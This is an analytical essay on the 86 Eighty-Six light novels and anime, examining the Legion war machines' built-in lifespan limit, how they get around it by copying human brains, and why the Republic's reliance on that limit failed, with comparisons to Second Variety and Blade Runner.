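# The Legion's Built-In Lifespan Limit in 86 Eighty-Six and How It Fails

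## The Legion and their six-year limit

*86 Eighty-Six* is a Japanese military science fiction series by Asato Asato, illustrated by Shirabii, about a country that fights a war using supposedly unmanned machines and hides the people inside them. It is a series of light novels, which are short illustrated novels mostly for teenagers and young adults. The first volume came out in February 2017, after Asato won the grand prize in a contest for new writers, and the series has since reached fourteen main volumes. The English edition, translated by Roman Lempert, began with Yen Press' *86--EIGHTY-SIX, Vol. 1 (light novel)* (2019). A-1 Pictures adapted the series into a 23-episode anime, which ran from April 2021 to March 2022.

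In an interview with Mipon, Asato said the idea came from *The Mist*, a 2007 film set in a supermarket, and from imagining the same confinement across an entire country. In the novels, that country is the Republic of San Magnolia. Nine years before the story opens, the neighbouring Empire of Giad attacks it with the Legion, an army of fully autonomous combat machines that range from the Ameise, a scout, to the heavily armoured Dinosauria. The Republic loses half its territory, according to *Me Say War*, Nicoll's (2021) review of the first volume. The government pulls its citizens back into eighty-five sectors behind fortified walls.

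By the time the story begins, a revolution has overthrown the Empire, and its successor, the Federacy of Giad, is also fighting the Legion. People in the Republic hear almost nothing from abroad and know only part of this. In the anime's second episode, an instructor tells future officers that the Legion are thought to have wiped out their own makers. Sources outside the story disagree about whether the Legion rebelled. SF Encyclopedia's entry on the anime, *86*, says the Legion "went rogue and turned on the Empire". The fan wiki TV Tropes says the machines are technically still following the Empire's orders and attack the Federacy because it is not the Empire. On either account, the Republic has no enemy government left to surrender to or bargain with, which is why so much depends on the machines stopping by themselves.

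The Republic tried to build its own autonomous weapons but could not match the Legion's. Instead it fields the Juggernaut, which is officially a drone but has one of the Eighty-Six inside as its pilot. The Eighty-Six are the Colorata, everyone outside the silver-haired, silver-eyed Alba majority. Under the Special Wartime Peace Preservation Act, the government took away their citizenship and interned them beyond the walls, in an eighty-sixth sector that does not officially exist. Because the state no longer considers them human, it does not count their deaths and can boast that "not one fatality has taken place" since the Juggernauts arrived.

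The army supports the pretence by calling a Juggernaut's pilot, a conscript and often a teenager, a "Processor", as if the pilot were a drone's processor. The fan-written 86 - Eighty Six - Wiki explains the term as a cover for the use of human pilots, and the Japanese text writes it with characters that mean "information-processing device". The term is easy to confuse with the part of a Legion unit that expires under the lifespan limit, which is the machine's central processor.

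The two main characters live on opposite sides of the wall. Vladilena Milizé, or Lena, is a sixteen-year-old major and a Handler, an officer who directs a squadron of Juggernauts from the safety of the Republic's interior. She uses the Para-RAID, a device that lets distant people share their hearing and sometimes their sight and feelings. Shinei Nouzen, or Shin, also sixteen, is one of the Eighty-Six and captain of the Spearhead squadron, a unit of veterans on the eastern front. He has been able to hear the Legion since a near-death experience in childhood, so he can tell when an attack is coming.

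### What runs out

The lifespan limit applies to the central processor, which controls a Legion unit. The 86 - Eighty Six - Wiki's summary of the first volume attributes the expected end of the war to the lifespan of these processors. The armour, legs and guns have no comparable limit, so a unit that reaches its limit should still be in working order except for its processor. This makes little difference to a Republic that only wants the fighting to stop, unless the processor can be replaced. The Legion turn out to have a source of replacements in the brains of the dead.

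SF Encyclopedia gives the limit as six years. Gundam Link's fan page *What is the Legion in 86?* gives a more exact figure, 50,000 hours, but cites no volume or chapter for it, which makes it a weak basis for anything precise. The two figures are at least consistent, since 50,000 hours is about 5.7 years, which is about three and a half months short of six years.

If the limit really is a number of hours, a unit's lifespan also depends on which hours count. Every unit lasts 5.7 years if the clock runs continuously, but a unit that spends time switched off lasts longer if the clock runs only while its central processor is working. For example, one that stood idle for a third of its life would last more than eight and a half years. Gundam Link doesn't distinguish between the two cases and says that a nation able to defend itself for six years would survive. That is true only if the clock never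 pauses or the Legion never switch off.

### When the clock starts

When Lena meets Shin, the war has lasted nine years and the Republic expects the Legion to shut down within two more. The six-year limit cannot be counted from the start of the war, since machines that went into service on the first day would have stopped three years earlier.

If the limit is six years and two remain, the count began four years before the story, about five years into the war. In SF Encyclopedia's chronology of the anime, that is when the Legion go rogue. The Empire declares war in 2139, the Legion go rogue in 2144, and the story opens in 2148. Six years from 2144 is 2150, which leaves the two years that everyone in the Republic is counting on. With the fan page's 50,000 hours, the end would fall between the autumn of 2149 and the autumn of 2150, depending on when in 2144 the count began, which still fits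 a forecast of "within two years".

So the countdown most likely began when the Empire lost control. This is an inference from the dates, since the entry lists the events but does not link any of them to the start of a countdown. The years come from the anime, and the novels' calendar may differ; the fan wiki dates the same period by a Republic calendar, which puts the story in the year 367. The argument depends only on the intervals (nine years of war, a six-year lifespan, and two years remaining). Gundam Link's account fits less well because the revolution breaks out almost as soon as the Empire declares war, five years too early. The two versions are compatible if the revolution took about five years to win.

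Why should the fall of a government start a clock in every machine at once? A six-year limit on each central processor does not by itself produce a common end date. A unit built in the last year of the Empire ought to outlive one built in the first year of the war. There are at least two ways to get from the individual limit to the Republic's deadline:

- The Empire was the only source of new central processors. When it fell the supply ended, and 2150 is the date on which the youngest processors expire. Older machines should have been dropping out all along, and the Republic ought to be facing fewer of them each year.
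- The Empire periodically renewed the processors already in service, and the last renewal reached all of them at about the same time. In that case the Legion would stay at full strength until close to the end and then stop more or less together.

The dates fit both, and either way the forecast assumes that no new central processor has entered service since the Empire fell, because a unit that received one in 2148 would run until 2154. The Republic had some reason to doubt this even before anyone explained how the Legion were putting new processors into service. Its analysts believe that Legion production is slowing, according to TV Tropes, while the Spearhead squadron sees no slowdown and faces machines whose design and tactics keep improving.

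### A timer, or a part that wears out

SF Encyclopedia and the fan wiki both use the word "lifespan", which could mean either that the central processors wear out after six years or that someone built in a cut-off. If they wear out, the limit is a maintenance problem that the Empire would have handled with spare parts, and the Republic is hoping that the spares have run out. If there is a built-in cut-off, the machines are stopping because their makers wanted them to.

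Reviewers of the first volume read the limit as a cut-off. Anime UK News' *86* (2019) attributes the Legion's expected shutdown to an "in-built timer" but gives no reason for the timer. Nicoll writes that the Empire designed the machines to run down after a set time, adding in brackets "no robot uprising for the Empire!" Nicoll places the timer in the Legion's "native software", while the fan pages refer to the processor itself. The Republic's confident two-year forecast fits a timer better than wear, since parts wear out at different times. A limit of exactly 50,000 hours, if the fan page is right, would also suggest that somebody chose the number.

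The evidence for the motive is weaker than for the mechanism. The claim that the Empire wanted a guard against its own machines is Nicoll's interpretation, made as a joke in a review, and not a quotation from the novel. It is the obvious interpretation and may well be correct, but it is also the one that would occur to someone who already knows that the Empire fell and the Legion fought on. A timer would serve other purposes equally well. For instance, an army that needs new processors from the capital every six years is of limited use to a general who rebels.

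It is also unclear who set the limit. The Empire built the Legion, and Nicoll credits the Empire with the timer. According to TV Tropes, however, a conference call in volume 3 reveals that the template for the Legion's artificial intelligence came from the United Kingdom of Roa Gracia, and that the machines' basic design came from the Alliance of Wald's technology. Since the limit sits in the central processor, it could have come with the imported template, or the Empire could have added it afterwards.

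### The plan to wait

Because the Legion have a limited lifespan, the Republic concludes that it only has to outlast them, not defeat them. Martin notes in *Eighty-Six novel 1* that Asato lets characters and readers find things out at the same time, and the limit is a good example because it first appears as something that everyone in the Republic takes for granted. In the anime's second episode, an instructor giving a history lesson tells recruits that the Legion have a set lifetime and that the war will be over within two years, before Lena takes over the class and talks about the Eighty-Six instead. The scene is original to the anime; TV Tropes notes that the novel covers the laws against the Eighty-Six in the narration of volume 1, chapter 1. People are already planning for peacetime. In the fan wiki's summary of the first volume, Lena's friend Annette urges her to move from command to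 the research division, because "former military personnel" will not look good on a résumé once the war is over.

The citizens behind the walls lose little by waiting out the Legion, because the Eighty-Six die in their place. Nicoll puts the annual death rate in their units at 99 percent, and according to the fan wiki, only one recruit in a thousand survives the first year. These figures cannot describe the entire force. The same wiki lists 100,000 Processors in service in the year of the story, with ten thousand of them still alive two years later. Losses of 99 percent a year would have left ten. Presumably the figures describe new recruits, who die much faster than veterans. Even at the lower death rate implied by the wiki's totals, the Republic can hold the line only while it has more people to send. It is already down to child soldiers, and Shin tells Lena that it is running out of people.

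The government does not intend the survivors to come home, though it promises them citizenship after a term of service, which SF Encyclopedia gives as five years and the fan wiki as six. (If it is six, the match with the lifespan limit seems to be a coincidence.) Those who live long enough end up in squadrons like Spearhead, and the army then orders whoever is left on a "Special Reconnaissance Mission" deep into Legion territory, with a month's supplies and no support. In the anime's eighth episode, Lena's superior, Jérôme Karlstahl, explains that other countries would shun the Republic if they ever learned how it had treated the Eighty-Six. Nicoll spells out the implied schedule, in which the Republic uses up the Colorata before the machines run down and then covers up what it did.

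The Republic therefore needs the Eighty-Six to last only until the Legion stop. This explains why it sends its most experienced pilots to die, which would otherwise be a bizarre way to run a defence, since they are the few who have learned how to survive against better machines. The Republic would have a selfish reason to keep them alive if it thought the war might go on for another ten years, but it is sure of the date the war will end, so it can treat them as a problem to get rid of before then.

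## How the Legion outlive the limit

The Legion get their new central processors from the people they kill. Shin explains this to Lena in volume 1, chapter 4, "I Am Legion, for We Are Many", and in the anime's fifth episode. The Empire modelled the original processor on the human brain, so the brain of a dead soldier can stand in for a part that the Empire no longer supplies. The replacement goes roughly like this:

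1. A unit's central processor approaches the end of its six years.
2. The Legion recover a soldier's head. Most come from the dead, whom the Republic forbids the Eighty-Six to bury, but TV Tropes' *Characters / 86 EIGHTY-SIX* also describes "headhunter" units that go after unusually talented enemies.
3. The Legion take over the structure of the brain, along with whatever the person was thinking at the moment of death.
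4. The unit carries on with the new structure in charge. The old limit no longer applies, and the machine is cleverer than it was before.

The Legion started making this change early. In the anime's sixth episode, a scene set four years before the main story shows Shin finding his brother's headless body on an old battlefield. The Republic's deadline was then about six years away, so the machines were collecting heads long before it. By the time Lena takes command of Spearhead, they have had years to do it.

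### A brain or a copy of one

Accounts of the series disagree about whether the Legion use dead pilots' actual brains or copies. The 86 - Eighty Six - Wiki's summary of volume 1 describes the Legion "taking hold of" the brains, which could mean there is living tissue inside the machines. Random Curiosity's *「私も一緒に」 (Watashi mo Issho ni)*, a review of the fifth episode, adopts that reading and describes the Legion as machines turning into cyborgs. USA Anime's *86 episode 5* allows for either real brains or direct copies, while SF Encyclopedia says that the Legion copy the minds of the Eighty-Six they kill.

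The evidence suggests that the Legion use copies of their victims' brains rather than the originals. In the fifth episode Shin describes them as copying the brains, and two later events are hard to explain if the destroyed machines held the only versions. According to TV Tropes, Shourei's mind moves to a second machine after Shin destroys the first. Kaie's voice returns in volume 4 even though the squadron had apparently destroyed the unit that carried it.

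The Legion still need the original brain once, to read its structure. A reader commenting on the Random Curiosity review adds that this destroys the brain, and that the copy goes into an artificial nervous system made of liquid nanomachines. A comment is weak evidence, but the claim about liquid nanomachines has some support. TV Tropes says that a Legion unit's processor consists of them, and that they leak out as a silvery fluid when the unit is damaged. In the fan wiki's summary of the novel, Shourei reaches for his brother's cockpit with hands made of micromachines.

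The copy doesn't expire, even if it runs in the same sort of liquid as the original processor. The simplest explanation is that the limit was part of the Empire's processor design, and the Legion removed it when they replaced that design with a human one. This would fit a built-in timer better than a part that wears out, since the material would presumably keep wearing out no matter what structure it held.

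### Black Sheep and Shepherds

In the fan wiki's summary of volume 1, a unit that has taken over a damaged brain is a Black Sheep, and a unit that has taken over an undamaged one is a Shepherd. The distinction matters because only a Shepherd can command. Fan pages do not always make this distinction. TV Tropes at one point describes Shepherds simply as harvested human minds, although it separates the two types elsewhere on the same page.

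The original Legion relied on numbers, and human pilots and tacticians could usually outthink them. A Black Sheep is smarter and more adaptable, as USA Anime notes, but little of the person survives in it beyond a last thought, which it repeats over and over. It still needs something else to tell it where to go.

A Shepherd keeps the memory and personality of the person it came from, and can think at a human level. It directs other units over the Legion's network, often from inside a 100-ton Dinosauria. According to TV Tropes, ordinary Legion must withdraw when their losses outweigh the value of the objective, but Shepherds are exempt from this rule, so an army under a Shepherd may keep attacking long after a purely mechanical one would have withdrawn. The Alliance of Wald, which has nobody with Shin's hearing, worked out that Shepherds existed solely from how human the Legion's tactics had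 become.

A Shepherd differs from the dead person it was copied from, though. SF Encyclopedia says these copies keep their sentience but not their sanity. According to TV Tropes, the Legion don't copy empathy because it would be useless to them, and their programming keeps a Shepherd in constant bloodlust. The Legion also inherit some human weaknesses. A Shepherd can lose its temper or fall for a trick that would never have worked on the old machines, and in volume 12 the Alliance fools the Legion with false information.

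The Legion may have got the idea of running on human minds from Zelene Birkenbaum, their chief developer. The same TV Tropes page says she uploaded her own mind into a prototype Ameise after being mortally wounded, and calls her the original Shepherd. The Legion have no capacity for creative thought, so they may have copied her method and used it on their enemies. This is a guess from the order of events, and TV Tropes does not make the connection.

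### What Shin hears

Shin knows this because he can hear the Legion. He gained the ability through a near-death experience six years before the story, when his brother Shourei strangled him and a priest who was looking after them revived him. According to the fan wiki, Shin first heard the Legion as a mechanical wailing. Human voices gradually replaced the mechanical ones, and one day he recognised his brother's among them.

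That change is the best evidence anyone in the Republic has about the lifespan limit. The Republic's analysts can only estimate when the old processors will run out, but Shin has heard the Legion replacing them. He can also tell from the voices that there are far more Legion than the Republic believes.

The Para-RAID only passes on the voices Shin hears, although the Random Curiosity reviewer suspected at first that they were a side effect of the device. Anyone who connects to Shin through it hears them too, including his own squadron, who are used to them. Earlier Handlers were not, and several broke down or killed themselves, which gave him a reputation as a pilot who drives his Handlers mad.

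Lena finds out the same way. One of the squadron members she talks to most is Kaie Taniya (call sign Kirschblüte). In the anime's third episode, Kaie's Juggernaut gets stuck in a marsh that Lena failed to spot, and a Legion unit destroys it. Two episodes later, Shin warns Lena of a Legion attack that headquarters hasn't told her about, and asks her to disconnect because the attackers include Black Sheep. She refuses. During the battle she hears a crowd of people in distress, including Kaie repeating her last words, and panics.

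Kaie clearly shows what a Black Sheep preserves. Her voice is recognisable, but she does not answer Lena or seem to know that the battle in which she died is over. She also has no control over the machine. The Legion have kept enough of her brain to run a weapon, and they seem to have kept her final thought only because it came with the rest.

That evening Lena surprises Shin by calling him back and asks what she heard. He tells her about his hearing, the Black Sheep and the Shepherds. He explains that the Legion have found a way past their lifespan limit, so they will not shut down in two years, and the Republic is going to lose.

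Lena believes him, partly because she has just heard a dead friend speak from inside an enemy machine, but she has no comparable evidence to show her superiors. In the anime, she decides that she and Shin should end the war by destroying the Shepherds within a year. The Legion would be much easier to fight without their commanders, but they would not shut down as the Republic expects, because the Black Sheep have also outlived the limit.

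### Shourei

Shourei Nouzen, Shin's older brother, shows how much more of a person a Shepherd retains. He attacked Shin in a rage after their mother's death, then left for the front before he could bring himself to apologise. As a pilot, he saved the young Lena from the Legion attack that killed her father. The fan wiki dates his death to five years before the story. According to TV Tropes, a headhunter took his head, and Shin later found the rest of his body.

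In volume 1, Shourei commands the huge Legion force on the eastern front from a Dinosauria. In the anime's eighth episode, Shin expects that destroying him will throw the Legion into confusion and give Lena a chance to escape the country. But Shourei's goal is to protect his brother Shin from the Republic, not to win the war. He has come to believe he can do this by taking Shin's head and making him part of the Legion too.

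This purpose decides the fight between them. Shin sets out to face Shourei alone during Spearhead's final mission, and in the fan wiki's account of the novel he makes a mistake and loses consciousness. Shourei could kill him then, but he wants Shin intact, so he reaches out to tear open the cockpit instead. Lena, who has taken control of the Republic's artillery with Annette's help, fires at them both. Shourei shields his brother with his micromachine arms, not realising that the shells are duds. Shin wakes up and shoots him at point-blank range. As the machine dies, Shourei slips his hands into the cockpit to say goodbye.

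TV Tropes argues that the Legion's programming twisted Shourei's real wish to protect Shin, and what happens next supports this. The Legion try to save Shourei by downloading him into a spare Dinosauria, but rushing the transfer badly damages the copy. The damage also seems to free him from the Legion's control. He still wants to protect Shin but no longer wants to take his head, and he spends the little time he has left escorting Shin and the other survivors towards the Federacy, whose soldiers destroy him when he arrives.

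Destroying a Shepherd's machine may not eliminate the Shepherd, because the Legion can sometimes recover the commander by transferring it to another body. This is a last resort, since the transfer often ruins the copy.

### Why Shin shoots the dying

Shin shoots wounded comrades in the anime's first episode, before anyone has explained the Black Sheep, so it looks like ordinary mercy towards people who are beyond help. The sixth episode reveals his other reason when he kills Daiya Irma, a fellow Spearhead member dying after a battle, so that the Legion can't harvest his brain.

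Killing someone is not enough to keep the Legion from using their brain, since the Legion prefer the dead. The shot has to ruin the brain. A badly aimed one might only turn a possible Shepherd into a Black Sheep, which would spare the Eighty-Six a clever enemy commander but still leave the person among the Legion. Shin also has to reach a wounded pilot before the Legion do.

The pistol Shin uses once belonged to Isuka, a captain he served under earlier in the war. When Isuka was mortally wounded, he gave Shin the pistol so that Shin could end his suffering. He also advised Shin to save the last bullet for himself, which is practical advice for a pilot alone in Legion territory.

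Shin continues the practice after he escapes to the Federacy, where he kills his fatally wounded friend Eugene Rantz, a Federacy officer. He also extends it to people he was too late to save. In the tenth episode, the five survivors of Spearhead are travelling through the old Empire and could avoid a fight, but Shin goes back to an abandoned town to destroy the core of a damaged Black Sheep whose voice he can hear. He thinks of the dead as trapped in the machines and would rather use ammunition on them than leave them there.

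### Sheepdogs

Volume 4 makes it doubtful that he can free them all. By then the Legion have overrun most of the Republic, and Lena and Shin lead an attack on a Legion factory beneath its former capital, Charité. According to TV Tropes, the Legion there dissect captured humans and perform lobotomies on an industrial scale to turn ordinary Legion units into a third type, the Sheepdog.

The name and this description come only from TV Tropes, though two reviews point to the same development. Martin, in *86 volume 4*, mentions a "broadened and revised use of a long-standing gimmick" without revealing it. Manga Bookshelf's *86 –Eighty-Six–, Vol. 4* (2020) calls how the Legion have used the Republic "disturbing and also disgusting".

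A Sheepdog runs on human brain structure but, like a Black Sheep and unlike a Shepherd, lacks a full personality and memory. It seems that a Black Sheep has lost most of its mind because the brain was in poor condition, whereas the Legion deliberately reduce a Sheepdog's mind to the parts useful in combat. This gives them a more intelligent rank and file without thousands of would-be commanders pursuing personal goals. Sheepdogs are still sensitive to the Shepherds above them, and according to TV Tropes, the Shepherds' fear and paranoia can spread to them and make them fight less well.

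TV Tropes doesn't specify whether the Legion still need one brain for each machine. It puts the number of brains they took from the Republic at ten million, enough for a large force even at one per machine. But if the Legion can copy a brain structure once, there is no obvious reason they can't do it again, and Kaie's return in volume 4 suggests that they do. Manga Bookshelf found her return annoying because an earlier scene had seemed to send her to the afterlife. That may be a fair criticism of the plotting, but her return would make sense if the machine the squadron destroyed held only one of several copies. In that case, a single unburied soldier could supply the Legion with processors indefinitely.

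## Why the limit failed and which controls remained

According to TV Tropes' *86 EIGHTY-SIX*, the Legion copy the simpler minds they take into many units, but a stricter limit applies to the advanced ones. The same page says that the Republic's scientists discovered the lifespan limit by studying wreckage. A Legion unit shuts down after 50,000 hours if it stops receiving updates from headquarters. The updates ended when the Empire fell, so the whole army should shut down at the same time.

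That would make the limit a dead man's switch, a control that acts when a regular signal stops. It would explain why the countdown began with the fall of the Empire and why the same date applies to machines of every age. This explanation comes from a fan wiki that cites no chapter for it, but it fits the dates.

The limit was never much use to the Empire's enemies, because the Empire could keep renewing its machines for as long as it existed. The Republic was relying on a safeguard that the Empire had built for its own purposes, and the Republic had no way to repair that safeguard if it broke.

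### What the limit depended on

For the Legion to stop on time, four things had to be true:

- Nothing else could do the job of the expiring central processor.
- The Legion could not carry out the replacement themselves.
- Any substitute was too scarce to keep a whole army running.
- Somebody was checking that the machines were really going to stop.

This list is an analysis of the plot, not Asato's stated view. Checking would not have stopped any machines, but it could have given the Republic years of warning.

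The central processor was a bad place for the limit because its design came from an attempt to run a human mind on a machine. 86 - Eighty Six - Wiki's summary of volume 5, *Death, Be Not Proud*, gives the history under chapter 1, "Melancholy of Monsters". Viktor Idinarohk (Vika), a prince of the United Kingdom of Roa Gracia, removed his dead mother's brain and tried to bring her back. He was five at the time, according to TV Tropes. When the attempt failed, he put his research on a public network, where Zelene Birkenbaum, a major developing autonomous weapons for the Empire, noticed it. Her work on it led to the Legion.

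When the Legion put a dead soldier's mind into a machine, they were doing roughly what Vika had set out to do. Roa Gracia has also done it with its Sirins, humanoid machines that run on the brain patterns of mortally wounded volunteers, with the memories wiped. The limit would have been much harder to get around if it had been built into a part that the Legion couldn't replace with something found on the battlefield.

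The Legion also needed no human help, since they scan the brains themselves and have automated factories. Nicoll attributes their escape to their ability to adapt to adverse conditions, and says they took on new minds after discovering the timer in their software. If that order is right, the machines could detect the limit and had years left to work on it.

The Legion didn't need a fear of death to get around the limit. Their orders were to fight, and a machine that has shut down can't fight. TV Tropes says their chief developer might have meant them to outgrow what the Empire expected. If so, the way around the limit may have been there from the beginning.

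### The burial ban

The Republic made the substitute plentiful by leaving many intact heads on the battlefield. Since it claims that the Juggernauts have no pilots, it can't admit that there are bodies to collect, and it forbids the Eighty-Six to retrieve, bury or cremate their dead. Martin notes that it even purges their records when they die.

Martin's review for USA Anime treats this as the central irony of the fifth episode. Martin accepts that the Republic was right about the remaining two years, but says the leadership "utterly failed to consider" that the Legion might adapt. The ban then guaranteed the Legion a steady supply of brains. The Eighty-Six could have warned the Republic, but because of the persecution, hardly anyone except Lena would listen to them. To keep the problem from growing, the Republic would have had to completely rethink how it treated them.

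The criticism is fair, but lifting the ban would probably not have saved the limit. Someone would still have had to reach each body before the Legion did, and even a few missed bodies would have left the Legion with enough minds to copy. In the manga version of Kaie's death, her squadmate Anju Emma tries to destroy the body before the Legion can scan it, and fails. The Federacy gives its soldiers graves, yet its pilots still carry small pistols to kill themselves rather than be captured.

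The ban probably mattered more for the number of Shepherds. The Legion can't multiply them as freely as the simpler types, so each undamaged brain counts. The Republic also supplied undamaged brains through its Special Reconnaissance Missions, from which nobody could have recovered the bodies even without a ban. According to TV Tropes, the volume 3 conference call reveals that most of the Shepherds other countries are meeting come from the Republic's Eighty-Six, so the Republic's policy had made the war harder for those countries.

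Asato has written one version of events without the Eighty-Six. In "A Possible Kind World", the last chapter of volume 10, Shin's father finishes an artificial intelligence for the Republic's army. The Republic then has real drones and never persecutes the Colorata. Millions of people who die in the main story survive, but the war is still going on in 2148, two years before the Legion are due to stop, so the chapter leaves open whether the limit would have held.

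### Why nobody noticed

If all the Legion were due to shut down on the same day, a working limit would still have left their army at full strength in 2148. The slowdown in Legion production that the Republic's analysts believed they saw would not have shown whether the limit worked, because the limit controls how long a processor runs, not how fast a factory works.

Examining the processors of recently destroyed machines would have been a better test. The Republic's scientists had discovered the limit from wreckage, so they could presumably have discovered the replacements the same way. By the time of the story, though, the people who fought among the wrecks were Eighty-Six, and their Handlers worked from behind the walls. Looking from the air was close to suicidal because the Legion have mobile anti-aircraft units and swarms of small jamming machines that clog a plane's engines. Lena's father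 took her on an observation flight when she was a child, and the Legion shot them down.

The poor quality of the Republic's army added to the problem. The Legion had destroyed the regular forces at the start of the war, and TV Tropes describes their replacements in 2148 as officers who get drunk on duty and chase women. Civilians were already calling for demobilisation, which was reasonable if they believed the forecast. But expecting the Legion to disappear in two years also gave the Republic little motive to improve its defences.

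Lena told her superiors in the Republic's military that the Legion had found a way past their shutdown date and were massing for a final attack. According to TV Tropes, the rest of the military initially dismissed this. She had little credibility with the army, which had demoted her and put her under house arrest for firing its artillery without permission to help Spearhead. But the Republic did not have to rely on her word, since the Alliance of Wald managed to detect the Shepherds without Shin's hearing.

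### The fall of the Republic

The Legion attack in force before the forecast comes true. Volumes 2 and 3 cover the offensive, as do the sixteenth and seventeenth episodes of the anime. The machines break through the Gran Mur, the Republic's fortress wall, and invade the capital. Most of the effective resistance comes from Lena, who has prepared with a few like-minded Handlers. Annette's addition to the Para-RAID lets Lena connect to all the remaining Processors at once.

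Lena opens the eighty-five sectors to the Eighty-Six and asks them to fight. A surprising number agree, mainly because the Republic's power plants and food factories improve their chances of survival. Others hold out in the internment camps. Lena is counting on the Eighty-Six not to take revenge on the citizens while they need the factories, and for the most part they don't. At Spearhead's old base, the chief mechanic, Lev Aldrecht, and his crew stay behind and die to give 23 young pilots time to escape. 86 - Eighty Six - Wiki describes this as their attempt to atone for years of watching children go to their deaths.

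Relief from the Federacy arrives two months later. Lena then transfers to the Federacy and meets Shin in person about two years after they last spoke, so the Republic probably fell before the date it was waiting for. In that case, even a limit that nobody could evade would have come too late. The Republic's plan to wait also needed a defence that could last until then.

Defeat changes few minds among the surviving Alba, who still hope to build a purely Alban nation even after foreigners and Eighty-Six have helped win back their territory. They later lose that territory again. BookWalker's *THE PRICE OF PEACE*, the blurb for volume 12, refers to an evacuation with "massive casualties on both sides" and to a homeland that Lena has lost forever.

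### Orders from a dead empire

Besides the lifespan limit, the Legion's dependence on humans had kept them in check. The original machines were not very intelligent, and the Empire repeatedly had to send human troops to cover their weaknesses, so the Legion could not easily do without their makers. Using human brains removed both this dependence and the lifespan limit. It also led the Legion to take some people alive instead of killing everyone they met, because a living prisoner provides a better brain than a decaying corpse.

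The Legion later overcame other apparent limits. They first attack by air in volume 5, using a catapult called the Zentaur to throw light units over the front line, and by volume 11 they can bombard cities from orbit. It isn't clear that anyone ever forbade these attacks. The Empire may simply not have given the Legion the equipment for them.

The Legion's obedience has lasted better than its lifespan limit. If the Legion is still following the Empire's orders, as TV Tropes claims, this control works but makes things worse, because the government that could have changed the orders no longer exists.

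The Legion's orders may have survived the change of processor when the expiry date did not because the expiry date stopped the Legion from carrying them out. Machines that rebuild themselves to carry out a mission would keep the mission and drop whatever interfered with it. This is an inference, but it fits the case of Shourei, who stayed subject to the Legion's programming until the damage to his copy freed him.

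The Federacy has little information that would help it change the orders. The revolution destroyed most of the documents on the Legion's design, and the original creators died before the war. Federacy engineers tried to reverse-engineer the machines but produced only unmanned scouts, the only kind of unmanned machine their public will tolerate.

The Federacy has the last Empress, Frederica Rosenfort, a child whom its provisional president, Ernst Zimmerman, adopted after faking her death. If the Legion still obey the Empire, an order from her is the obvious thing to try. But the machines would have to receive the order and verify that it came from her, and being Empress is evidently not enough. In volume 12, according to BookWalker, she is dismayed by "her own powerlessness".

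### Zelene Birkenbaum

The allies' best hope of finding another way to stop the Legion is Zelene, whose mind survives in a white Ameise they call the Merciless Queen. In volume 5 she leaves a message, "Come find me", and the Federacy and Roa Gracia send an expedition to capture her. She appears at the end of chapter 4, "Ex Machina", surrounded by Dinosauria, and withdraws into the snow without a fight.

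By volume 7 she is a prisoner. Yen Press' blurb for *86--EIGHTY-SIX, Vol. 7 (light novel)* says that three countries may learn "the secret to stopping the Legion once and for all" by analysing her, but it doesn't describe a method. Four volumes later the Legion begin their bombardment from space, which they had kept secret from her. TV Tropes concludes that the intelligence from her capture was worthless.

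That verdict seems too broad if it includes her knowledge of the original design. She may still know how to shut down the old machines even if she doesn't know about a new weapon. But her ignorance of the weapon shows that the Legion can withhold plans even from a high-ranking commander, and any shutdown procedure she remembers would have to work on machines that have since replaced their processors.

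The lifespan limit appealed to the Republic because it required no action from anyone, but nobody could bring the date forward. Someone would have to send a shutdown command and get it through the Legion's jamming, though they would know within minutes whether it had worked.

### Stopping them one at a time

Until someone finds such a command, people have to fight the Legion machine by machine. The Shepherds' human attachments sometimes make this easier. Kiriya Nouzen, once Frederica's knight, has become the mind of the Morpho, an enormous railway gun. When he is about to blow himself and his enemies up, Frederica exploits his longing to see her again and delays him until Shin can destroy him. In volume 5, Lena uses Shin as bait for the Phönix, a fast new Legion unit whose main aim is to capture him. Both tricks depend on knowing one particular machine's goal, so they don't work against an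 army.

Shepherds are also harder for the Legion to replace than ordinary units. TV Tropes lists their limitation under the heading "Only One Me Allowed Right Now", which suggests that only one copy of such a mind can be active at a time. This limit still seems to apply, but a commander can survive the destruction of its unit. In the anime, though not in the novel, Kiriya moves to an Ameise after losing the Morpho and has to be shot a second time.

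The remaining control is to destroy the Legion's factories. The Legion can copy minds indefinitely but still need bodies to put them in, and TV Tropes considers destroying the factories the only way to defeat them. The Republic was too weak to try. The Eighty-Sixth Strike Package, a Federacy unit under Lena and Shin, spends volumes 4 to 9 attacking factories and new weapons in one country after another. The bombardment in volume 11 undoes all of this progress in a day, and the new weapons turn out to have been distractions. Manga Bookshelf's review of volume 13 finds the main characters "exactly where they were" at the start of the series.

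### "Second Variety" and *Blade Runner*

According to SF Encyclopedia, Shin reads Philip K. Dick's 1953 short story "Second Variety" in the first novel, and its plot is somewhat similar to that of *86*. In Dick's story, American forces fight the Soviet Union with small robots called claws, which attack anything alive. Radioactive tabs keep the claws away from the American soldiers. But the underground factories that design and build the claws without human supervision start to produce models that look like people, including a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear. These models talk their way into bunkers on both sides, and the tabs don't save the Americans.

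The protection fails for much the same reason as the Legion's limit: people designed it for one kind of machine and then left the machines to redesign themselves. But a tab is supposed to work every day, so a soldier finds out immediately when it doesn't, whereas the Republic could go on believing in its limit for years because the limit wasn't due to take effect yet.

In Ridley Scott's 1982 film *Blade Runner*, a lifespan limit holds. The Tyrell Corporation makes replicants, artificial humans for dangerous work in space, and gives its latest model only four years to live in case it develops emotions of its own. Roy Batty, who leads a group of escaped replicants, knows about the limit and badly wants to remove it. He tracks down the company's head, Eldon Tyrell, and asks for more life. Tyrell explains that the limit has been part of Batty's biology since he was made, and that every attempt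 to alter it afterwards has killed the subject.

Batty has no separate part he could swap for someone else's, and Tyrell, who knows the most about his body, can't help him. Batty dies on schedule, but only after killing Tyrell. The authorities in the film never rely on the limit alone. They send a police officer to hunt down the escaped replicants, even though all of them will soon die anyway.
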